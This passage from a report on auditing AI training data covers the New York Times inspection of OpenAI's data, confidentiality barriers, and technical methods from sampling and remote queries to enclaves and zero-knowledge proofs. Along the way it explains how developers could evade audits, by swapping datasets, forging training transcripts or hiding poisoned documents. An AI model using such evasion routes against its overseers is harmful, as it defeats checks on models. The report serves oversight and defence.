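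OpenAI argues that training is fair use, and the US government supports it. The court had not ruled by early November (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*). A win for OpenAI would give developers much less reason to hide data they obtained lawfully.

Developers who fear being sued over their training data have a strong motive to keep it secret, but this fear is a weak justification because the people who would sue may have valid claims. Developers can still fairly object to a safety audit being used to gather evidence for plaintiffs. An auditor looking for tampering could agree not to record who owns each document, but an auditor checking whether the developer obtained its data lawfully would need to record this.

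### Contracts with data suppliers

Developers license some of their training data, and a licence may forbid them to share it. OpenAI obtained a collection of more than 1.8 million New York Times articles from the Linguistic Data Consortium, which supplies language data for research. PPC Land reports that the licence allowed only non-commercial linguistic education, research and technology development.

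Licence terms are the weakest of the six barriers. A licence that forbids passing on copies may still allow an auditor to search the data on the developer's computers. If it doesn't, the developer can ask the supplier for permission. OpenAI says it has partnered with more than 20 publications, and writing to 20 suppliers would take a few weeks. New contracts can include a clause that permits audits. A developer that cites a contract as a reason to withhold data should at least show the contract to the auditor, who may need to check whether the developer was allowed to train on the data.

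### Security

Developers have good reasons not to send auditors a copy of their training data. Someone who knows which sites a developer scrapes, and how it filters them, could plant documents that pass the filters. Stolen training data could also expose private information.

Legal and commercial concerns are much weaker reasons to refuse auditors supervised access to the training data than to refuse them a copy. OpenAI described its training data as several hundred terabytes. Copying 300 terabytes over a one-gigabit-per-second connection would take about four weeks, and the developer ought to notice. Filtering rules and lists of sources are far smaller and easier to steal, so they need stricter protection than the text itself.

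### Inside the New York Times inspection

The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023, and other publishers brought similar cases. Each side in an American lawsuit can demand relevant evidence from the other, so the publishers asked OpenAI how much of their work it had used. OpenAI invited them to search the training data themselves. The publishers were OpenAI's opponents in court, but they faced many of the problems an auditor would.

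OpenAI proposed that the publishers' lawyers and experts inspect its training data in a single room in San Francisco, on laptops it supplied. The judge, Ona Wang, called this arrangement a "sandbox". In a joint letter with OpenAI to Wang in November 2024, the publishers reported that they had spent 27 person-days there and found millions of their works, but the two sides disagreed about nearly everything else.

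| Dispute | The publishers' account | OpenAI's account |
|---|---|---|
| Late start | OpenAI took months to agree to inspection rules, until 4 October | The data was available in early June, and the final rules were effectively its original offer |
| Nearly a dozen disruptions in the first week | OpenAI's system had severe and repeated faults | The publishers' consultants overloaded it with malformed searches |
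| Software | OpenAI refused some tools and delayed others | It installed hundreds; some requests were irrelevant or for software that doesn't exist |
| Lost search results | OpenAI engineers erased programs and results from one machine | The Times requested a change that wiped folders on a temporary drive, and no data was lost |

The erasure happened on 14 November. eDiscovery Today's *OpenAI Accidentally Deleted Potential* (2024) reports that the publishers' team had already spent much of the month searching, and had spent more than 150 hours by the time it wrote to the judge. OpenAI recovered most of the data, but with problems in the folder structure and file names. OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times’ lawsuit* says the Times only had to run its searches again. Even if so, an auditor with a three-week deadline could have lost a large part of the audit.

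No public copy of the San Francisco rules is as informative as the ones Microsoft agreed to for a separate inspection. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order Re* (2025) covers data used to refine OpenAI's models after their initial training:

- Inspectors work in a secure room on a secured laptop, and give five days' notice. They can't bring in phones, cameras or storage devices.
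- They can request their own licensed software seven days ahead, and Microsoft can't unreasonably refuse it.
- They can't copy training data into their notes, but can record file names, numbers of matches and similar statistics. They may take the notes away each day.
- Microsoft may watch from outside the room, but only to prevent unauthorised copying. It must provide a separate, unmonitored room nearby.
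- Inspectors can request limited extracts. Microsoft has seven business days to supply them or object, and a judge settles any dispute that remains.

Auditors could use most of these rules as they stand. The rule on notes is especially good because it protects the text while letting inspectors keep the figures they need for a report. Illinois lets developers restrict notes without guaranteeing that auditors can keep such figures.

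The most serious dispute is over whether the publishers needed to do all this searching. In September 2024 OpenAI told the court that it did not "currently have tools to search [the training datasets] efficiently". In a motion for sanctions, the News Plaintiffs (2026) allege that OpenAI had already searched the data for their work and produced those searches only nine months later. They say this came out when an OpenAI witness testified for a second time in April 2026. The judge had ordered the second session after finding him badly prepared for the first, according to a news story reposted by Currier.

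OpenAI denies obstructing the publishers. MLex's *OpenAI says news outlets’ sanctions motion seeks to ‘rewrite history’* (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying it had spent "hundreds of hours and millions of dollars" on the process. The sanctions motion was still pending in September.

By then the publishers had identified 10.8 million works they said OpenAI had infringed, so the inspection produced evidence. But by their count, it had taken at least fourteen motions, eleven hearings and six court-ordered settlement conferences. An auditor has no judge to appeal to and much less time. Before searching anything, the auditor should ask the developer for every relevant search it has already run on the data, and get a signed answer.

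### Rival clients and stolen notes

Developers also have reason to worry about their secrets after an audit, because the same auditor may work with their rivals. METR, for example, has examined models from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. An auditor that learns how one developer filters its data can't forget this when it advises or tests another. But auditors are useful partly because they apply what they learn from one client to their work for others.

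A workable rule would let auditors reuse what they learn about types of faults and how to find them, but not what they learn about a client's methods or sources. For example, an auditor could tell the next client to check for leaked test questions in translated web pages, but could not reveal which client had the problem. Large accounting firms can also assign separate teams to competing clients, which would be difficult for a firm as small as Apollo.

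An auditor that keeps copies of several developers' data would also attract thieves, who could steal all of it by breaking into one small firm. Leaving the data with each developer removes most of this risk. The auditor's notes and draft reports could still reveal a weakness that the developer hasn't fixed, so they need protection too.

### When a court wants the audit papers

Confidentiality agreements generally don't override a court order. Cooley, a law firm that advises technology companies, warns that findings from audits under the Illinois Act could become evidence in investigations and lawsuits. It suggests companies review the role of legal privilege, which protects some communications with lawyers from disclosure.

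Legal privilege is hard to reconcile with an auditor's independence. A developer might strengthen its claim to privilege by having its lawyers direct the audit, but the auditor would then be working for the developer's legal defence. In 1984 the US Supreme Court refused to give accountants' working papers a similar protection from the tax authorities, partly because an independent auditor serves as a "public watchdog". AI auditors could face the same argument. California's new law will also require auditors to keep their evidence for at least ten years, which gives plaintiffs a long time to request it.

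Lawsuits can force AI developers to disclose a wide range of internal material. In March 2026 Judge Wang ordered OpenAI to hand over parts of its president's journal and 88 million records of its models' outputs, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026). Developers that expect such orders may show auditors less, and auditors may take fewer notes.

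One possible compromise is the rule for US air accident investigations. People suing for damages can't use the National Transportation Safety Board's accident reports as evidence, but they can still seek the underlying facts from the airline or manufacturer. A similar rule for AI could keep safety auditors' papers out of copyright cases without letting developers hide the training data from the court. But an injured person might never learn what evidence to look for, so the protection should be narrow and shouldn't cover evidence that the developer lied to the auditor.

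### Telling a real secret from an excuse

A legitimate secrecy claim can still go too far. The publishers also wanted to see users' conversations with ChatGPT, and agreed to accept a sample of 20 million with identifying details removed. OpenAI (2025) then objected to producing the whole sample, citing legal research on how anonymisation fails. Its users had a real interest in privacy because they had no part in the lawsuit. But Maisel and Brook (2025), lawyers for the publishers, had asked to see the conversations only through a secure environment.

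According to the News Plaintiffs, OpenAI itself had proposed a sample of 20 million conversations. When it handed them over that December, it had made more than 19 billion redactions, roughly a thousand per conversation. Judge Wang called the result "unusable". Protecting privacy justified removing names and addresses, but not so much text that nobody could study the conversations.

A developer that objects to disclosure should therefore identify the particular files and the harm that disclosing them would cause, and offer another way to answer the auditor's question. The objection should also be consistent with how the developer treats the same data elsewhere. If hundreds of employees and contractors can open a file, it is hard to argue that one supervised auditor should not. Someone other than the developer should settle disputes, as the judge did for the publishers.

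A refusal to show an auditor the training data should count against the developer only if it is unreasonable. If the data would identify a hospital's patients and there is no safe way to give access, the developer does nothing wrong by refusing. But the auditor still hasn't seen the data, so they can't report that it is sound.

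## Ways to examine training data without handing it over

Once an auditor has a copy of the training data, no technical barrier stops the auditor from sharing it or using it for something else. *Exploring Relevance of Data Privacy Enhancing Tech for AI Gov Use Cases* calls this the copy problem. To avoid it, the developer can keep the data and release only answers to the auditor's questions. The auditor then needs some reason to believe that the answers are true and that they describe the data actually used to train the model.

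### Supervised reading rooms

The simplest arrangement is a supervised search on the developer's own computers, like the New York Times inspection of OpenAI's data. The auditor supplies the search terms and software and can take away notes and statistics, but none of the training text. This seems to be the only method publicly documented as having been used on so much of a frontier developer's data.

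The auditor still has to trust the developer to load all of the training data onto those computers, and the developer has to trust the auditor's discretion. For the most sensitive material, Brundage and colleagues suggest admitting only part of the audit team, on site and under a restrictive confidentiality agreement. If that is still too risky, an AI model could read the material and write a summary. The auditor would then have to trust the summary too, which the developer could influence if it chose the model and wrote its instructions.

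Reading rooms suit questions that need human judgement, such as whether a patient's notes support the label "sepsis". They are much worse for finding rare faults, because people read slowly.

### Random samples

An auditor who can't read the whole data set can read a random sample. The auditor submits a list of randomly chosen positions and gets back the records at those positions.

If a share *p* of the records is faulty, each draw misses the faulty records with probability 1 − *p*, and *n* draws all miss them with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The chance of finding at least one is therefore 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which reaches 95% when *n* is about 3/*p*.

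| Share of faulty records | Draws for a 95% chance of finding one | Reading time at one minute each |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 300 | 5 hours |
| 0.1% | 3,000 | 50 hours |
| 0.001% | 300,000 | 5,000 hours |
| 250 in 260 million | 3.1 million | 52,000 hours |

The number of draws needed depends on how common the fault is and hardly at all on the size of the data set. Three thousand draws are enough to find a fault that affects one record in a thousand, whether the developer has a million records or a billion. But the fault in the last row is as rare as the poisoning attack described earlier, and no team of readers could find it by sampling.

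These figures also assume that the auditor recognises every faulty record. An auditor who notices only one in ten needs to sample ten times as many records. Even if 3,000 sampled records are all sound, the auditor can say with 95% confidence only that less than 0.1% of the data is faulty, which in a dataset of 260 million documents could still mean nearly 260,000 faulty ones.

Sampling works much better for measuring something common. If 10 of 1,000 randomly chosen patients are children, the true share is probably between 0.5% and 1.8%. That range is precise enough to show that the supplier of a sepsis model had few children's records.

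### Remote queries

An auditor can search every document without reading any by sending the data's owner a program to run. OpenMined, a non-profit, makes free software called PySyft for this purpose. According to OpenMined's *How to audit an AI model owned by someone else (part 1)*, the auditor first downloads mock data, which has the same layout as the real data but invented contents. The auditor writes a program, tests it on the mock data and sends it to the owner. If the owner approves, the program runs on the real data and the auditor receives the result.

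The developer has good reason to inspect the auditor's program, since a dishonest auditor could write one that hides whole documents inside an innocent-looking table of results. But by inspecting it, the developer also learns exactly what the auditor is looking for.

PySyft's first pilots were on social media platforms. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems* (2025) describes a 2023 project in which outside researchers studied data on the videos Dailymotion had shown its users, without seeing the data itself. This removed the need for an extensive legal review. OpenMined ran similar projects with Twitter and LinkedIn.

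EleutherAI's *third party evals* describes a later pilot that used training data for a language model. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, hosted more than 200,000 documents that the evaluator could search but couldn't see. The evaluator searched for three common biological agents, as stand-ins for dangerous ones.

| Search term | Relevant documents that the search found | Search results that were relevant |
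|---|---|---|
| *subtilis* (a soil bacterium) | 79% | 79% |
| RSV (a respiratory virus) | 60% | 11% |
| influenza | 57% | 21% |

The search missed more than 40% of the influenza documents. The cause was simple word matching rather than PySyft, and a search by meaning might have found more of them. An auditor who can't read the results will struggle to notice such a problem, so EleutherAI recommends that evaluators measure how well their search works before they submit it. It also suggests that the data's owner could release a few of the documents for closer study.

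EleutherAI inspected the roughly 60 flagged documents itself and gave the evaluator only a summary. In a real audit, a developer in that position could withhold an embarrassing result. It could also run the program on different data, and EleutherAI did not resolve how an evaluator would detect the switch.

The pilot had fewer than 260,000 documents, compared with 260 million in the last row of the sampling table. Computers can search many more than that, so the number of documents is probably not the main obstacle. Approval is more likely to cause delays, because an audit may need dozens of follow-up queries and someone at the developer has to review each one.

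### Adding noise to protect individuals

Even a total can reveal a secret about one person. Suppose an auditor asks how many patients in the training data have HIV, then asks again but leaves out anyone born on 3 May 1961 in a certain village. If the answers are 212 and 211, and only one patient fits that description, the auditor has learnt that patient's diagnosis.

Differential privacy prevents this by adding random noise to each answer. Take two data sets, *D* and *D′*, that differ only in one person's record. A method of answering is differentially private if, for every set of possible answers *S*,

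Pr[answer from *D* is in *S*] ≤ e^ε × Pr[answer from *D′* is in *S*].

The number ε (epsilon) sets how strong the protection is. At ε = 0.1, including a particular person's data can make any answer at most 10.5% more likely (e^ε ≈ 1.105), so nobody can infer much about that person from the answer.

One person can change a count by at most 1. The usual method for a count adds noise from a Laplace distribution, which is symmetric with a sharp peak at zero. The noise has a standard deviation of √2/ε. At ε = 0.1, that is about 14, and the noise changes the count by less than 30 in 95% of cases.

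If the training data includes 2,000 children, the auditor will usually see a figure between 1,970 and 2,030, and the noise makes no practical difference. If it includes five, the auditor might see 19 or −9. An auditor who sees 19 can't tell whether the true number is zero, five or 40. The method works for checking whether a large group is well represented, but not for finding a few unusual records.

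Repeating the question doesn't get around this. The average of 100 noisy answers would have a standard deviation of only 1.4, but the values of ε add up, so the total would be 10 and the guarantee would be almost worthless. The data's owner therefore has to limit the total and refuse further questions once the auditor reaches that limit. An auditor should use up this limit only on questions about personal data. A count of leaked test questions reveals little about any individual, so the developer has no privacy reason to add noise to it.

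The auditor also has to trust whoever adds the noise, since a dishonest developer could report a false count and blame the difference on the noise. *Confidential Federated Computations* (Eichner, Ramage and colleagues, 2024) describes a related problem with data spread over many devices. Either each device adds its own noise, which makes the total too noisy, or everyone has to trust a central service. If 100 hospitals each added noise with a standard deviation of 14 to their counts, the total's noise would have a standard deviation of about 140.

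*Attesting Distributional Properties of Training Data for Machine Learning* (2023) considers secure multi-party computation, which avoids relying on a single central service. The developer splits each record into two random-looking parts and sends them to servers run by different companies. For example, to count the children among a set of patients, the developer could mark a child with a 1, split into 738 and −737, and an adult with a 0, split into 52 and −52. Each company adds up the parts it receives, and adding the two totals gives the number of children. Neither company learns anything about an individual patient unless they compare their parts, but both still have to trust that the developer split up the real data.

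### Commitments

Sampling and remote queries fail if the developer gives the auditor access to a different data set from the one it trained on. Suppose a developer trains a model on pirated books, then deletes them from the copy the auditor examines. That copy contains no pirated books, so neither 3 million draws nor a perfect search will find any.

A cryptographic commitment keeps a developer from secretly swapping the training data later. The developer runs the data through a hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short string of characters called a hash, and gives the hash to the auditor when training begins. Changing a single comma in the data produces a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make two files with the same one. If the developer adds random characters to each record before hashing, nobody can use the hash to test guesses about what the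 data contains.

A Merkle tree lets the auditor check that a document was in the data set without processing all of the data, which a single fingerprint of the whole set would require. The developer makes a fingerprint of each document, combines the fingerprints in pairs, makes a fingerprint of each pair, and repeats this until only one is left. To prove that a sampled document was in the original data, the developer shows the auditor the document and one fingerprint from each level of the tree. For 260 million documents, that is 28 fingerprints, which take up less than a kilobyte.

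Committing to a data set by making a fingerprint of it takes little computing. In *PAL*M*, Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues (2026) fingerprinted a 5.5-gigabyte collection of books in about three seconds. At that rate, one machine could fingerprint 300 terabytes in about two days. But the developer has to make the fingerprint at the time of training, because one made just before the audit could cover a data set the developer has already cleaned. Developers that expect an audit in Illinois in 2028 should therefore start making fingerprints well before then.

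A commitment shows only that the data set existed on a certain date and hasn't changed since. It doesn't prove that the developer used the data, or that it declared all the data it used. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023) gives the example of a developer that first trains a model on its own private collection and then continues with the data it has declared.

A commitment to a data set also preserves any errors in its records. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) cites research that found licensing and attribution problems in many widely used data sets. An auditor who finds a wrong licence label in committed data knows only that the label was already wrong when training began.

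### Proof-of-training-data

An auditor can connect the data to the model by examining how the developer trained it. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) defines a proof-of-training-data as a procedure by which a developer convinces a verifier that particular data produced particular weights. The procedure should, with high probability, pass an honest developer and fail one that lies about the data.

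In Choi and colleagues' proposal, the auditor receives a transcript containing the data in the order of training, the code and settings, and a series of checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved during training. Repeating all of the training would be the most thorough check, but a government that did this for every developer would need as much computing power as all the developers combined. The proposal therefore combines several checks that need less computing power.

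The auditor can repeat a short stretch of training, for example by starting from checkpoint 40, training on the data listed for the next stretch, and comparing the result with checkpoint 41. The two won't match exactly, because of small random differences in how the hardware calculates, but a large gap suggests the transcript is false. The sampling formula applies here too. If 10 of 1,000 stretches are false, repeating 20 random ones has only an 18% chance of catching any.

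A test that needs less computation can cover every stretch of training. Models predict a passage unusually well just after training on it, but this advantage fades. The auditor therefore measures how much better the next checkpoint predicts each declared passage than similar text the model has never seen.

This test can also put an upper limit on how much of the declared data the developer skipped. Skipped passages would behave like unseen texts, so about 10% of them would improve as little as the lowest tenth of unseen texts. If only 2% of all declared passages improve that little, the developer can have skipped at most about 20% of them (2% divided by 10%).

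The developer must also fix the random starting weights and the order of the data in advance. Otherwise it could pick starting weights close to those of the finished model, or arrange false data so that training appears to produce that model. *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* (2024) explains that if two different transcripts for one model both pass, the model appears both to have trained on certain examples and not to have trained on them. A developer could use this to hide that it trained on a pirated book. Choi and colleagues argue that fixing the order beforehand rules out the forgeries known when they wrote.

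They tested their methods on GPT-2 and on models of up to a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model). The checks added as little as 1.3% to the computing power used in training. But they say the methods are not provably robust, and that a verifier will almost certainly miss a change to only a few records. So a developer could probably leave 250 poisoned documents out of the transcript without being caught.

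Another problem is that the auditor sees all of the data and weights, so the developer would still need a reading room or some other protection. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) also points out that the procedure doesn't work when the developer doesn't know all of the data beforehand. This happens in reinforcement learning, where a model learns from the results of its own attempts. The limitation is serious because developers now use a lot of reinforcement learning.

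*Training Witnesses* (2026) proposes a low-overhead record of training, designed so that a developer can't cheat in only a few places. If this works, auditors would need to check far fewer steps. For example, if a developer had to falsify 10% of the steps to cheat, checking 29 random steps would give a 95% chance of catching it.

### Trusted execution environments

A trusted execution environment, or enclave, is a protected area of a computer that keeps its memory encrypted, so even the computer's owner can't read it. The chip uses a secret key, built in by the manufacturer, to sign a fingerprint of the software in the enclave, a step called attestation. The auditor and the developer each check the signature before sending anything in. The auditor sends a program or a set of test questions, the developer sends its data or model, and only the result they agreed on comes out.

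This removes the need to trust the developer to run the right program, but the parties have to trust others instead. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) explains that a manufacturer and a cloud provider could break the protection by working together. The software inside the enclave also must not leak anything, so both sides need to inspect it or know someone who has.

In August, Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) announced in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* that Google DeepMind had let outsiders test its Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite model in this way. AVERI, a non-profit that works on AI auditing, used questions that no model had ever processed, and Singapore's AI Safety Institute used its own private set. The testers couldn't see the model's weights, and Google couldn't see the questions, which should therefore remain usable for testing later models.

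Trask and colleagues acknowledge that the protection had gaps. Some of Google's code was proprietary, so the testers couldn't inspect all of it, which AVERI knew and accepted. The enclave ran in Google's cloud, and Google's own services signed and verified the attestation. The arrangement therefore protected better against an accidental leak than against deliberate cheating by Google.

The pilot protected test questions and weights, but the same approach could also protect training data. *Google Cloud & MLCommons launch secure MedPerf tests* (Mitchell, 2026) describes a service that tests medical models on patients' records without exposing the records or the model's code. A hospital could use a similar service to check a supplier's sepsis model on its own patients' records.

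### What enclaves cost

Early prototypes were very slow. In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) ran safety tests on a compressed version of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model. Processing 100,000 tokens cost $5.80 in the enclave, about 48 times the $0.12 it cost on an ordinary graphics chip (GPU). Most of the difference was because their enclave couldn't use a GPU. They expected an enclave with a GPU to cost about five times as much as ordinary processing.

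*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) reports that, after some changes to software and settings, models on this newer hardware ran almost as fast with the protection on as with it off.

Preparing and approving an audit now takes more time than the computing does. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes a 2024 trial with Anthropic and the UK's AI Safety Institute that took 28 minutes. Moving files and running the test took only 71 seconds. The participants spent the rest of the time on preparation and approval, even though they were all on one call and the test used only GPT-2 and five rows of data. An audit of valuable secrets would take much longer to approve.

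In Schnabl and colleagues' design, the enclave also publishes a signed record of the result, so later users can check that they are talking to the version of the model that the auditor tested. That would prevent one of the most common ways an audit goes out of date.

### Training inside an enclave

An enclave can also prove which data trained a model. Chantasantitam and colleagues had an enclave fingerprint each record as it was used in training, then sign a statement linking the data, the settings and the finished weights. An auditor who already has the developer's commitment can check that the fingerprints match it without seeing any records.

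| Task, with the data stored on disk | Time without fingerprints | Time with fingerprints | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calculate statistics for a large collection of books | 332 minutes | 577 minutes | 74% |
| Train GPT-2 (124 million parameters) on the books | 401 minutes | 425 minutes | 6% |
| Fine-tune Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters) on 52,000 examples | 258 minutes | 262 minutes | 1% |

Fingerprinting adds about 2.4 milliseconds per record, whatever the task. That is a large increase for calculating statistics, which takes only four milliseconds per record, but a small one for training, which takes much longer. The first column already includes the time added by running in an enclave, so the increases measure only the time added by fingerprinting.

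If training starts from random weights inside the enclave, the statement shows that the developer used the data and nothing else. If the developer starts from an existing model instead, the auditor also needs a similar statement for that model and any earlier model it was built from.

These results come from a single GPU, while frontier developers train on many thousands at once. Chantasantitam and colleagues leave training across many machines for future work. They also exclude physical attacks on the hardware. This exclusion matters a great deal for audits because a developer that trains in its own data centre can open the machines, so it has the best chance of attacking them. Using someone else's data centre would help, as would inspections.

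Enclaves could eventually replace some reading rooms. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) describes a system that runs language models on private documents inside an enclave, while a different company's model monitors and rewords their output. An auditor could ask whether any document describes how to make a certain toxin and get an answer without reading the documents. But one of the tests used only 250 documents, and the auditor would have to allow for the models' mistakes.

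### Zero-knowledge proofs

Zero-knowledge proofs let a developer convince an auditor that a statement about secret data is true without revealing anything else about the data. Roughly, the developer turns a calculation into a large system of equations. The auditor then checks the equations at randomly chosen points, where a false result would almost certainly fail. The parties have to trust only the mathematics and the software that implements it, not a chip manufacturer.

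The 2026 survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* describes how a system called ZkAudit applies this to training data. The developer commits to the data and the weights, and proves that training on the data produced the weights. An auditor can later ask a question, such as how many of the patients were children. The auditor then receives the answer with a proof that it is correct for the committed data, which in principle is almost exactly what an auditor wants.

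The difficulty is cost. Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *zkLLMPoT*, compare several systems, including their own.

| System | Model | Parameters | What the proof covers | Time to make the proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZkAudit | Image classifier | 3.5 million | One training step | 328 seconds |
| Kaizen | Image classifier | 10.1 million | One training step | 882 seconds |
| Confidential-DPproof | Simple statistical model | 41,000 | Training with differential privacy | 100 hours |
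| zkLLMPoT | Language models | 1.1–1.5 billion | One test on 512 tokens | 41–59 seconds |
| zkLLMPoT | Language model | 13 billion | One test on 512 tokens | 131 seconds |

Kaizen is too slow to use in an audit. At its speed, proving 100,000 training steps would take almost three years for a model thousands of times smaller than a frontier model.

zkLLMPoT's figures look far better because it proves something much easier. The developer commits to the finished weights, the auditor then chooses the test questions, and the developer proves what score the model gets. The developer can't adjust the model after seeing the questions, but the proof doesn't cover the training data. The developer also sees the questions, so the auditor can't safely reuse them on a later model, as it could in the Gemini pilot.

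Even for this easier job, the times are somewhat optimistic, because Liang and colleagues added up measurements of separate parts of the calculation, using artificial inputs, rather than timing a complete proof. Committing to the weights took another two to three and a half minutes for the smaller models, though a developer has to do that only once per model. Checking a proof took less than half a second, so regulators and customers could easily do it themselves.

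### Which method suits which question

Most audit questions need a combination of methods, because those that can search everything are poor at judging what they find.

| Audit question | Most practical approach now | What would make the answer more reliable |
|---|---|---|
| Did test questions leak into the training data? | Remote search of all the data, with exact counts | A commitment made at the time of training, and proof that the developer used no other data |
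| Are some groups under-represented? | Random sample, or a noisy count if the group is large | A commitment, so that the developer can't add records before the audit |
| Did the developer obtain the data lawfully? | Reading room, with contracts and download records | Confirmation from the suppliers, since no cryptographic method can show that a licence is valid |
| Did someone tamper with the data? | Scan of all the data, then human reading of suspicious documents | Running the scan in an enclave, so that the developer can't alter it |
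| Why does the model behave as it does? | Search for related data, then close reading of a small part, such as human ratings | Proof-of-training-data for that part, to confirm that the developer used it |
| Did this data, and no other, train the model? | Proof-of-training-data in a reading room, which can miss small changes | Training in an enclave or a zero-knowledge proof, if either becomes practical for frontier models |
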